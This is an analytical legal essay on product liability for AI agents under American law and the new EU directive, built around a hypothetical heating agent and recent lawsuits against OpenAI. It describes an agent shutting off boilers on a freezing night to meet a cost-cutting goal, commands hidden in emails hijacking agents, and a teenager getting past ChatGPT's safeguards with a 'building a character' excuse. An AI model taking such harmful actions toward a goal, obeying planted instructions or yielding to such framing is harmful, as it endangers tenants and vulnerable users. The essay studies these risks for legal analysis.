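Clune points out that the 1998 Restatement's test was a move back towards the Learned Hand formula, as its drafters freely admitted. The Supreme Court of California had used similar reasoning in *Pike v. Frank G. Hough*, a negligence claim over an earth-moving machine whose driver couldn't see a person standing up to 48 feet behind it. The court weighed the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the burden of preventing it, and concluded that a jury could find the manufacturer negligent for leaving off two rear-view mirrors.

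The same comparison works for a safeguard in an agent. If $c$ is the yearly cost of the safeguard per deployment, $u$ the share of deployments that would be unprotected without it, $p$ the yearly chance of an accident in an unprotected deployment and $L$ the loss from each accident, then leaving the safeguard out is a defect when

$$c < u \times p \times L$$

Suppose the developer in the heating case has 10,000 deployments, one accident happens each year for every 2,000 unprotected deployments, and each accident costs 100,000 euros. Without a confirmation step, the developer should expect five accidents a year and a loss of 500,000 euros. Adding the step costs 20 euros per deployment, including the time customers spend answering requests, or 200,000 euros in total. If the step prevents all five accidents, it averts more than twice its cost, so an agent without it is defective.

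But this developer did include the step. Suppose it is on by default and 4 percent of deployers turn it off. That leaves 400 unprotected deployments, which means one accident every five years on average and an expected loss of 20,000 euros a year. A lock to stop anyone turning the step off would cost 5 euros per deployment, or 50,000 euros a year, to prevent 20,000 euros of harm, so leaving out the lock is not a defect.

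The tenant's injury would be just as serious, but the claim that the agent needed a lock would fail. The design test can therefore leave a risk with the deployer before anyone raises misuse as a defence. The tenant would have to rely on a different defect or sue the landlord for negligence.

The result depends heavily on the share of deployers who turn the step off, put here at 4 percent. If more than 10 percent of deployers turned the step off, the lock would be worth its cost. At 20 percent, roughly the share of fully automatic sessions among new users of Anthropic's coding agent, the expected loss would be 100,000 euros, twice the cost of the lock.

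Changing any of the other numbers far enough would also reverse the result. The lock would be required if it cost less than 2 euros per deployment, if each accident cost more than 250,000 euros, or if there were more than one accident a year for every 800 unprotected deployments. An accident rate that high is more plausible than it looks, because people who turn confirmations off want the agent to run unattended and so may be more likely than other customers to have no caretaker who would notice a cold building.

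Whether the lock is worthwhile also depends on the number of customers. If it is mostly engineering work that costs a fixed 50,000 euros a year, it becomes worthwhile above 25,000 deployments. A widely used agent could then be defective for lacking a lock that a niche product can reasonably omit.

The tenant's lawyers can improve their chances by proposing a cheaper alternative design. A lock on every confirmation would annoy many customers, including those whose agents only sort email. A lock only on actions that could injure someone might cost 1 euro per deployment, or 10,000 euros in total. If this narrower lock prevented the same accidents, leaving it out would be a defect. The developer's best reply would be that its software can't reliably identify which actions could injure someone.

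According to Clune, courts have also differed on whether to weigh the costs and benefits of the whole product or only those of the missing safety feature. Suppose each deployment saves its owner 100 euros a year in energy. The agent's total benefit is then 1 million euros, which exceeds the 500,000 euros of harm it would do without any confirmations. It would therefore pass if jurors weighed the whole product, but fail if they weighed only the confirmation step. Weighing only the missing feature makes more sense, because customers could have had both the savings and the confirmations.

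Jurors will rarely see figures this clear. *Barker* lists factors without assigning them weights, so two juries could reasonably reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

### Safer designs for agents, and how to prove them

A claimant could propose several alternative designs for an agent. Some of them would have done nothing for this tenant.

| Alternative design | Effect in the heating case | Useful evidence |
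|---|---|---|
| Narrow default permissions | The agent could turn the heating down but not off | Rival agents that start with fewer permissions |
| Confirmation before irreversible acts | The landlord would have had to approve the shutdown, if the step could not be turned off | Tests of how often people refuse dangerous requests |
| Undo | The heating would come back on, if someone or something noticed the cold in time | Tests of how quickly and completely the agent can reverse an action |
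| Spending limits | None, though they would help someone whose agent made an unauthorised purchase | Caps in rival products, and the developer's records of past losses |
| Resistance to planted instructions, such as commands hidden in an email the agent reads | None, unless an outsider had tricked the agent | Results of simulated attacks with and without the protection |

Test results are usually the most direct evidence. Soule's experts used crash tests to argue that similar collisions did not normally break the wheel bracket or cause such severe ankle injuries. The tenant's experts could similarly give the agent the landlord's instruction in a simulated building on hundreds of freezing nights, with and without the proposed safeguard, and count how often it shut the boilers down. The developer would probably object that the simulation was unrealistic or that the safeguard also blocked harmless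 actions.

A rival's product shows that a design is feasible, but not that it is better overall. In *Soule*, the experts pointed out that the Ford Mustang's frame limited how far a loose wheel could travel. General Motors answered that the Mustang's design was not clearly safer in every kind of collision, and that at least one newer Ford had adopted the Camaro's design. In *Barker*, a competitor offered outriggers, but only as an option on a loader that could lift loads to 40 feet instead of 32.

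Comparisons between agents are likely to be just as messy. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites OpenAI documentation for agents whose approval rules customers can configure, and Google documentation for subordinate agents that use tools without asking the user each time. A claimant injured by an agent that never asks for approval could point to OpenAI's approach as an alternative design. But OpenAI's settings also allow fully autonomous operation, which would help the developer in the heating case argue that an off switch for approvals is normal.

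Internal documents could reveal the costs of a safeguard and the developer's reasons for leaving it out. In February 2026 a San Francisco court ordered the coordination of twelve cases against OpenAI in which the claimants blame ChatGPT for psychological harm. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the claimants will seek the company's safety evaluations and the records of its red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, imagine a company whose staff debate how much an AI tool should hedge its answers and decide on less hedging because customers prefer clearer answers. After an accident, a claimant's lawyer could present that debate as proof that the company knew about the danger and put sales first.

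That reading isn't always fair, because a developer that never discussed a lock would have no embarrassing emails about it but would also have been less careful. If the developer in the heating case had written down the comparison of 50,000 euros with 20,000, that document would be its best evidence under the risk-utility test, although jurors might dislike seeing a price put on an injury.

Most of the designs in the table add restrictions around the model rather than change the model itself, so a claimant can describe them without explaining why the model behaved as it did. This is harder to do when the claim is about how the model was trained, and the National Law Review casts doubt on whether the usual analysis of alternative designs fits language models.

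### When the accident itself is the evidence

If a product fails badly enough, a claimant can ask the jury to infer a defect without saying what it was. Section 3 of the 1998 Restatement allows this if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not caused solely by something other than a defect present at the time of sale. This rule, which lawyers call the malfunction rule, grew out of negligence law. A classic negligence case, decided in England in 1863, involved a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by.

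*In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2013) shows how similar reasoning can work for software. Ida St. John testified that her Camry sped off when she lifted her foot from the brake at a stop sign, and that braking did not slow it as it crossed a school yard. Her side's experts never found the exact error that would have opened the throttle, but they testified that the code was needlessly exposed to errors that could corrupt memory and stop the task controlling the throttle. The judge, applying Georgia law, let a jury decide whether the design was defective. He thought the lack of any trace of a software failure was inconclusive because the software did not record its own failures.

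The Third Circuit was less generous to the plaintiff in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (2026). Millentine Coates said that the airbags in her 2002 Ford Explorer went off for no reason in 2016 and made her crash into a hillside. The module that controls the airbags had recorded neither event. She argued that losing the data was as bad as losing the product, but the judges held that she couldn't use the malfunction rule because the vehicle and the module were still available. Her expert had recommended taking the module apart, but nobody had done so. The judges added that she would have lost even under the rule, because fourteen years of use, three owners and several repairs made it too speculative to say that any defect dated from the original sale. They were predicting the law of the U.S. Virgin Islands, and other courts disagree about whether the product must be missing.

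The malfunction rule would do little to help the tenant on the known facts. The agent was told to cut costs and found a way to do so, which doesn't look like a breakdown, and the tenant can already name a specific defect in the off switch. The rule would be more useful if the landlord had asked the agent only to record the temperature and found the boilers off the next morning. The landlord's carelessness wouldn't necessarily defeat the inference of a defect, because the rule excludes only accidents caused solely by something other than a defect.

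Even then, *Coates* could be an obstacle. If the developer still had the same version of the agent and its logs, a court might expect the tenant's experts to examine them before the tenant could rely on the accident alone. If the developer had replaced that version and deleted the logs, the tenant could argue that the product was gone and that the tenant had nothing to do with it.

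## How does the new EU directive decide that an agent is defective?

The European Union applies one definition of a defect to every kind of product in every member state. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the definition doesn't mention costs or alternative designs. The new directive keeps the core of the 1985 definition, but adds factors that suit software and gives victims more help in proving a defect in a product they can't examine.

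### When and where the new rules apply

The directive covers products that reach the EU market, or that a business first uses there, after 8 December 2026. The European Union corrected the wording of that date in May 2026, and the new rules now start when the old ones end under Article 21.

Developers keep changing agents, which can make it unclear whether the old or the new directive applies. Recital 40 of the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) treats an update as a substantial modification if it alters a product's purpose or risk enough to make it a new product. The modified product counts as reaching the market on the day of the update. An agent launched in November 2026 could therefore come under the new directive after a major upgrade in 2027, while a series of small fixes would probably leave it under the old one.

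Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and Article 3 generally forbids them to make its rules stricter or more lenient. Germany has done so. The government's bill to replace a statute of 1989, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), went to parliament in February. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Bundestag passed the new law on 8 October and that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. In Austria, the justice ministry's draft had not become a government bill by 4 December.

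The delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Until Austria implements the directive, a tenant in Vienna would have to sue under the Austrian statute of 1988. Judges can interpret that statute in line with the directive only as far as the statute's wording allows. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, advises Austrian developers to act as if the new rules already applied.

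### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims prove that someone's fault in building or using an AI system had harmed them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In *Neue europäische Produkthaftung*, Ebers, Gsell and colleagues (2025) expect the withdrawal to give the product liability directive wider influence. But the tenant's claim against the landlord for carelessness still depends on national law, and that directive's rules on evidence don't apply to it.

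In October 2026 members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the proposal. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. The directive already treats an agent on the market much like a charger. The rules she wants on testing and development would go further, because Article 11 exempts a manufacturer that proves it had not placed the product on the market or put it into service. Jahangir (2026) explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents involving agents have drawn attention to harm during testing.

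Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. That is a weak answer to someone who has been hurt, because the Act lets regulators demand information from developers and fine them, but those fines don't cover a victim's costs, such as a tenant's hospital bill.

### How much safety people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. Recital 30 makes the test objective, so a court must consider what the public at large may expect, not what the particular buyer or victim expected.

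The public includes tenants, whereas comment i to the American section 402A refers to the ordinary buyer. The word "entitled" also matters, because most people might predict that an AI agent will sometimes mishandle a boiler and still be entitled to one that doesn't endanger anyone when it does. A developer would therefore gain little by showing that the public distrusts its products.

The standard gives less guidance on how much safety is enough. Recital 30 gives life-sustaining medical devices as an example of products that people may expect to be especially safe, because a failure is so dangerous. By the same reasoning, an agent that controls boilers should be safer than one that sorts email. But the same general-purpose agent may be used for both jobs, and its developer may not know which one a customer has given it.

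The recital could help victims of a widely used agent, because once a court has found one product defective, another court may treat a product from the same production series as defective without separate proof. This suits software, since thousands of customers may be running the same version. The developer could object that permissions and settings vary too much between customers for a finding about one agent to apply to another. That objection would be fairly weak if the defect was a switch that every copy had.

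### The factors that matter for agents

Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances and lists nine, including the product's design, its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. A newer factor is the effect of a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to recital 32, people may legitimately expect manufacturers to design software so that it doesn't behave dangerously. A manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should therefore remain liable for behaviour that causes harm.

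On a modest reading, that sentence means that if an agent is less safe than people are entitled to expect, it makes no difference that nobody at the company that built it foresaw the particular thing it did. Taken literally, the sentence would make developers liable for nearly every accident an agent caused, since all agents occasionally surprise the people who built them. That goes too far, because Article 5 gives a right to compensation only for harm from a defective product, and a recital helps judges interpret the articles but can't replace them.

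The recital also may not cover the heating agent. "Develop" suggests change over time, and the preceding sentence is about learning. The landlord's agent may run on a model that has learned nothing since its release but found a way of cutting bills that the developer had never considered. The tenant would answer that people have just as much reason to expect safe design from a product that improvises as from one that learns. This seems right, because the victim can't tell the two apart and the developer can guard against both.

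Courts must also consider how other products are likely to affect this one, if people can be expected to use them together. Recital 32 mentions smart homes as an example. A developer that advertises connections to heating systems should design its agent with boilers in mind, but it has a better defence if the landlord wrote the connection himself. The same factor could make the boiler's manufacturer a defendant. A manufacturer that lets outside software run its boilers should expect some of that software to send bad commands, so a boiler without its own frost protection might be defective too.

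A weakness in cybersecurity can also make a product defective. That wouldn't help this tenant, because the instruction came from the landlord, but it could help a tenant whose heating went off because a stranger had hidden a command in an email that the agent read. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, its failure to do so also counts towards a defect. This would apply if the developer had sold the agent as a frost alarm and it had failed to warn of the frost.

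### The date on which a court judges the agent

A court normally judges a lathe's safety as of the day the maker sold it, because the maker's control ended then. Under Article 4 of the directive, a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates, and under Article 7 the court considers the moment when that control ended. The German bill goes slightly further by making that moment the fixed reference date, while the directive lists it as one of the circumstances to consider.

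Suppose the developer launched the heating agent in March 2027 and the accident happened in January 2029. The agent runs on the developer's computers, so it was still under the developer's control when the accident happened. The natural reading is that the agent had to be as safe as people could expect in 2029. An off switch that was normal at launch might be unacceptable by then.

The tenant couldn't win merely by pointing to a newer agent without such a switch. Under Article 7(3), a better product or a later update isn't enough on its own to make the earlier one defective. Otherwise every safety improvement would count as an admission that the earlier version was defective, and developers would have a reason to delay improvements. But a court can still treat a rival's safer design as one piece of evidence among several.

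### Proving a defect without access to the model

Article 10 starts from the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The tenant has medical records, and perhaps the boiler's record of when it shut down, but the developer has almost all the other evidence.

The tenant would first ask for evidence under Article 9. If the tenant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The tenant might ask for the agent's logs from that night, the developer's tests of unsupervised agents and its records of similar accidents. Recital 42 covers documents that the developer has to create by compiling what it already has, so a court could order a readable summary of a million lines of logs. The developer can also request evidence from the tenant if it shows that it needs the evidence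 for its defence.

Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts must protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. A request for test results on heating systems is much more likely to succeed than one for the entire model and all its training data, which would probably fail. In the Bundestag's lobbying register, Lobbyregister (2026), the German industry federation BDI objects that the reform shifts the balance against industry and invites abusive lawsuits. It wants courts to interpret the new rules narrowly and protect trade secrets more strongly.

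Article 9 covers only evidence held by the parties to the claim, and recital 43 leaves evidence held by anyone else to national law. This gap could matter more for agents than for machines. If the landlord stored the agent's logs on his own server and the tenant sued only the developer, the tenant would have no right under the directive to see them.

Once the evidence is in, a court must presume a defect or a causal link in certain situations, unless the developer rebuts the presumption.

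| What the tenant shows | What the court presumes | Prospects in the heating case |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose evidence as required | A defect | Depends on how the developer behaves |
| The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | Good, but only if such a rule applied to the agent |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | A defect | Poor, because the agent did cut the energy bill |
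| The agent was defective and the harm is typical of that defect | A causal link | Good, once the tenant has established the defect |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever was too hard to prove, or both | Uncertain |

The recital's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The heating agent fits neither that description nor the American malfunction rule well.

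### What missing logs can do

The effect of missing logs depends on why they are missing. If the developer has them and won't hand them over, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the law required the agent to be able to keep logs and it couldn't, because under recital 46 this counts as a breach of a mandatory safety rule. The AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, but an apartment block's heating agent may not be one of them, and Stanciuc reports that lawmakers have delayed a core part of the Act.

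If instead no law required logs and the developer never kept any, it has nothing to disclose, and the missing logs don't create a presumption by themselves. If it kept logs but deleted them after the accident, national law largely determines the penalty for destroying evidence. In either case, the tenant could still try the last route in the table by arguing that the lack of records makes proof excessively difficult.

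That route was clearly written with AI in mind. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works or why its workings make the case hard to prove. The claimant must still show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The directive doesn't define "likely", but the recital contrasts it with the high degree of probability that national courts often require.

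For example, if a court normally requires about 90 percent certainty and the evidence makes a defect 60 percent likely, the tenant would lose under the usual standard but could win with the presumption. In countries such as Ireland, where a civil claimant need only show that something is more likely than not, the presumption may add very little. Ebers and colleagues note that the contributors to their volume widely agree that the new rules on disclosure and proof leave much unclear.

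These presumptions are most useful when nobody knows what went wrong. In the heating case, the parties may agree on the main facts, but they disagree about whether people were entitled to expect a safer design. That is a judgment about values, which the tenant can argue as easily as the developer can, so a court might well refuse to presume the answer. Access to the developer's tests could still help the tenant show how serious and how easily avoidable the danger was.

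### Defects that appear later

Even if the tenant proves a defect, Article 11 gives the developer several defences. The developer is not liable if it proves that complying with the law caused the defect, which could matter if a regulation had required the off switch. Two other defences are more likely to come up in disputes about agents.

Under the first defence, a manufacturer is not liable if the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. This protects the maker of a sound lathe that someone later damages. It protects software developers much less, because Article 11(2) removes the defence when the defect comes from software, updates or a lack of necessary safety updates, provided these are within the manufacturer's control. If a January update makes an agent more likely to switch equipment off, the developer can't defend itself by showing that the agent was safe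 in December.

A developer wouldn't necessarily escape liability by ending support for an old version. Control depends on whether the developer can supply updates, so one that could have fixed the agent but chose to work on something else may still be in control. Although Recital 51 says the directive imposes no duty to issue updates, a developer that doesn't issue a necessary safety update may have to pay for the accidents that follow.

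The developer can still use the defence when the cause lies outside its control, as when a customer declines to install a safety update. Customers rarely have that choice when the agent runs on the developer's servers, so the landlord's connection to the boilers is a more realistic example. Under recital 18, a manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection merely because it made the connection technically possible or failed to forbid it. If the landlord wrote faulty code that turned every request for less heat into a shutdown, the developer could argue that the defect was in that code and not in its agent.

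### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The other important defence, known as the development risk defence, covers defects that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed at the time. The standard is demanding because Recital 52 counts the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, whether or not the developer had it. If the product remains within the manufacturer's control after launch, the relevant period continues too, so the developer can't rely on the defence if research during that period makes the defect discoverable.

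The defence appears to conflict with recital 32, since unexpected behaviour is often behaviour that nobody had discovered. The conflict is smaller if the defect is the lack of protection against such behaviour. The developer in the heating case may not have known that its agent would shut off a boiler on a freezing night. But it did know that an unsupervised agent can choose harmful ways to reach a goal, which is presumably why it built the confirmations. Testing the agent in a simulated building could also have revealed the problem before the launch. The defence would be stronger if the agent had failed in a way that no existing test could have revealed.

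Article 18 lets member states remove this defence. They can keep existing national measures that do so if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new measures, but only for specific categories of products, and the measures must be proportionate and serve the public interest. A state that proposes a new measure must normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. Germany's bill kept the defence, but another country could try to make developers of agents that control equipment liable even for undiscoverable defects.

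### Will European judges compare costs?

Under the American risk-utility test, the developer in the heating case could leave out a lock on the confirmations, because the lock would have cost more than the harm it would have prevented. A European court's answer would depend on which side it took in a long-running disagreement over what people are entitled to expect.

In a 2009 case about airbags that had gone off without a collision, the German Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer's duty to adopt a safer design depends partly on how serious the danger is and what the design would cost. Gerhard Wagner, a German scholar of liability law, has argued for the same approach. On this view, nobody can decide how safe a design should be without comparing it with alternatives, and a judge who appeals only to expectations is making that comparison without admitting it.

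In 2001 an English judge took the opposite view in a case about patients who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. He refused to consider whether the blood service could have avoided the infections, or at what cost, because those questions belong to negligence. Supporters of this approach share Clune's worry about bringing back the burdens of a negligence claim. But in 2018 another judge of the same court departed from this approach in a case about metal hip implants, accepting that the costs and benefits of a design could be relevant.

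All three cases arose under the 1985 directive, and the new text doesn't settle the matter. The duty to consider all the circumstances leaves room for costs. Article 7(3) prevents a comparison with better products from deciding the case alone, which implies that someone will make that comparison. Recital 2, however, describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology. Wagner's view seems more realistic for design defects, since people can hardly be entitled to a safeguard that is impossible or ruinously expensive. But they may still be entitled to one that costs slightly more than the harm it prevents.

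A German court that followed the airbag ruling might therefore reach the same result as the American court in the heating case. A court that followed the blood ruling would ignore the cost of the lock, consider only whether tenants may expect that no single switch can remove every protection against freezing, and probably find a defect. Under either approach, it would be a defect to leave out the cheaper, narrower lock for actions that could injure someone.

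The tenant has two procedural advantages over an American claimant even if the court weighs costs. The directive doesn't formally require a claimant to propose an alternative design, as Texas does. It also doesn't offer a choice between separate tests, so the tenant couldn't lose by choosing the wrong one, as Harcourt did against Tesla. The developer's best remaining argument would be that the agent was safe as supplied, and that turning off the confirmations was a misuse the developer did not have to design for.

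## When does misuse free the developer from liability?

In both America and the EU, a developer usually cannot avoid liability by blaming a customer who ignored the manual if the misuse was foreseeable. Foreseeable misuse is use against the instructions or outside the product's purpose that the maker should have expected and designed for. The landlord in the heating case turned off the confirmations against the manual's advice, so the developer's defence depends largely on how foreseeable that was.

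### Three places for misuse in an American case

According to a comment in the 1998 Restatement, misuse can bear on whether the product was defective, whether a defect caused the harm, and how the parties share responsibility.

If the accident happened during a use that nobody could expect the maker to plan for, the product may not be defective. A kitchen chair should hold someone who stands on the seat to change a light bulb, but its maker need not design it for someone who balances on the backrest.

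Even the maker of a defective product escapes liability if a court decides that a later event was the real legal cause of the harm. In *Stahlecker v. Ford* (2003), a tyre failed and left a young woman stranded at night, and a stranger found and murdered her. Her parents sued the makers of the tyre and the car. The Supreme Court of Nebraska assumed that the tyre was defective, but held that the makers had no reason to foresee a murder. This defence is much weaker when a safety feature should have prevented the later event, as when a burglar gets in through a door with a faulty lock.

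Otherwise, misuse may only reduce the award. Most states lower a careless victim's compensation by the victim's percentage of fault, and a jury can usually assign a share to someone else, such as the landlord. In a state where each party pays only its own share, the developer would owe 30,000 of the 100,000 euros if the jury put 70 percent of the fault on the landlord. If the jury found no defect, the developer would owe nothing. States differ on whether the manufacturer has to prove misuse or the claimant has to disprove it.

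### A speeding driver and a locked boot

In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a man who had been drinking drove a Mercury Cougar at over 100 miles per hour in Louisiana. The tread came off a rear tyre, and the crash killed him and injured his passenger. The tyres were proven safe only up to 85 miles per hour. A federal appeals court still held Ford, which had fitted them to the car, liable because the speeding, though illegal, was predictable. Ford had given the Cougar a very powerful engine and marketed it to young drivers, so it should have expected some of them to go faster than 85.

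In *Daniell v. Ford* (1984), by contrast, a federal judge in New Mexico rejected the claim without a trial. A woman had climbed into the boot of a Ford LTD, intending to end her life, and shut the lid. She survived nine days inside, then sued because the boot had no inside release and Ford had not warned her about that. A boot is meant for luggage, and the judge thought it almost impossible that an adult would deliberately get into one and close it.

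But what counts as foreseeable can change. Several children died in car boots in the summer of 1998, and the federal road safety regulator then required an inside release in new cars from September 2001. Manufacturers could no longer say that nobody gets trapped in a boot, even if Daniell's reason for being there was very unusual. An agent's developer may not be able to claim ignorance of misuse for as long as Ford could, because an agent that runs on the developer's servers leaves records of what customers do with it.

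*Daniell* also shows that much depends on how a court describes the misuse. Adults rarely lock themselves in a car boot on purpose, but it is less rare for somebody to get stuck in one. In the heating case, the developer would describe a landlord who handed a building's boilers to an unsupervised agent during a hard frost, while the tenant would describe a customer who turned off the confirmations. Courts generally ask whether the maker could foresee the kind of use, not the exact chain of events, which helps the tenant. But almost anything is foreseeable if the description is broad enough, and the 1998 Restatement accepts that makers don't have to guard against every conceivable abuse.

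### When the customer removes the guard

New York's courts have been more lenient toward manufacturers whose customers tamper with a safety feature. In one case, a moulding machine caught the hand of Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had worked at a plastics company for three weeks. Reed-Prentice had built the machine with a transparent safety gate that had to be closed for it to run. Robinson's employer had cut a hole in the gate so that the machine could mould beads directly onto a cord. There was evidence that Reed-Prentice had known about such holes before the accident.

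In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer because the machine was safe when it left the factory and the employer had later destroyed a key safety feature. The court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for such a change, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". This is hard to reconcile with *LeBouef*, where foreseeability decided the case.

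The same court later limited the rule twice. *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986) concerned a forklift with a removable overhead guard. The court let the injured worker's claim go to trial because there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately built the forklift to work without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), another 17-year-old lost his hand in a supermarket's meat grinder after someone removed the guard. The court held that *Robinson* might block a claim about the grinder's design, but not a claim that the manufacturer should have warned people about using it unguarded.

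*Lopez* is the closest of these cases to the landlord's agent, because the landlord used a switch that the developer had supplied and did not modify the agent. *Robinson* would fit better if the developer had made the confirmations permanent and the landlord had written a small program to answer "yes" to each of them. New York's rule therefore gives developers a reason not to let customers turn confirmations off. The rule would backfire if customers responded by writing such programs, because developers would find it harder to tell which agents were running without supervision.

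### How the directive treats misuse

The European Commission's original proposal was more explicit about misuse than the final law. The 2022 text, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), required courts assessing a defect to consider "the reasonably foreseeable use and misuse of the product". Article 7 of the final law, adopted two years later, refers only to reasonably foreseeable use.

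Recital 31 restores much of what was cut from the article. It says foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse by a child or by a machine operator who loses concentration. This is still narrower than the proposal. Drunk driving is foreseeable but clearly unreasonable, so a manufacturer could argue that the adopted text no longer requires it to plan for drunk drivers.

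Recital 46 is narrower still. It describes which malfunctions are obvious enough for a court to presume a defect, and it covers unintended uses only if they could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Taken literally, this would exclude the driver in *LeBouef*, because speeding is predictable but not lawful. A court probably wouldn't go that far. It would be more sensible to read the recital as excluding people who use a product to commit a crime, but not everyone who breaks a rule while using it. The recital also concerns only this presumption, which is just one way to prove a defect.

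On that reading, an agent is not defective merely because a burglar could use it to plan a burglary. But if a criminal exploits a weakness in someone else's agent, that weakness can itself be a defect. Article 13 then prevents the developer from reducing the victim's compensation because the attacker also contributed to the harm. A developer might therefore owe the victim nothing if the criminal subscribed to its agent, but full compensation if the criminal hijacked a law-abiding customer's agent.

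Under Article 13, carelessness by the injured person can reduce the compensation or rule it out. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have avoided the damage.

### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had helped him plan his death. ChatGPT was answering him rather than acting as an agent, but an agent's developer would also use OpenAI's defence.

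In a November 2025 filing quoted by Futurism, OpenAI's lawyers responded that his death resulted from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, and that this had "caused or contributed to" the harm, in whole or in part. The wording covers every way misuse can matter in an American case. An unforeseeable use would weigh against finding a defect, a misuse that caused the death would defeat causation, and one that only contributed to it could reduce the award. Lawyers routinely plead every available defense at this stage, so the list doesn't show which argument OpenAI thinks is best.

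According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Raine had violated the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that they also cited a clause under which use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk".

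The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). He also accused the company of rushing the model to market without full testing and of changing its rules to require the model to engage in conversations about self-harm.

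The terms of use are weak evidence that this misuse was unforeseeable, since companies tend to prohibit the things they expect people to do. The workaround doesn't help OpenAI much either, because Raine's parents say he got past the warnings with harmless-sounding excuses, such as that he was "building a character", and a company that tests its safeguards would surely try that excuse. The 100 referrals could impress a jury more, although the family can answer that a system that detected the danger so often should have ended the conversation. OpenAI may have a stronger argument on causation, because the parents have to show that a safer design would have made a difference.

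OpenAI won't get a quick ruling on any of this. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated *Raine* with eleven other cases, although the family opposed this. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) also paused all twelve until a judge took charge of them. The petition for coordination blames design features such as a memory for intimate details, a human-like manner and a habit of agreeing with the user. If those features made people dependent on ChatGPT, as the claimants allege, then confiding in it at length was the use the design encouraged.

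The petition also cites OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If one in a million of those users thought of a particular misuse, that would be 700 people a week. A company with that many users will find it hard to argue that a misuse was too rare to consider, though rarity can still affect which precautions are worth their cost.

In July 2026, claimants' lawyers told the court that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Swift expects the litigation to last for years. Claimants filed four more suits in San Francisco in October, and the organisation behind them expects those suits to join the coordinated proceeding, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Eight state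 attorneys general sued OpenAI separately the same week. They allege that some of the company's guardrails are easy to circumvent. If this is true, it is harder for OpenAI to claim that it did not expect users to circumvent them.

The California court may also have to decide, before it considers misuse, whether product liability law applies. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

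### Users who harm other people

A developer has a better misuse defence when the user deliberately committed a crime. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, sued OpenAI in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, alleging that ChatGPT had given the gunman advice on the attack. She said OpenAI "knew this would happen" because it had happened before, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. OpenAI denied wrongdoing.

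In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi has since replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

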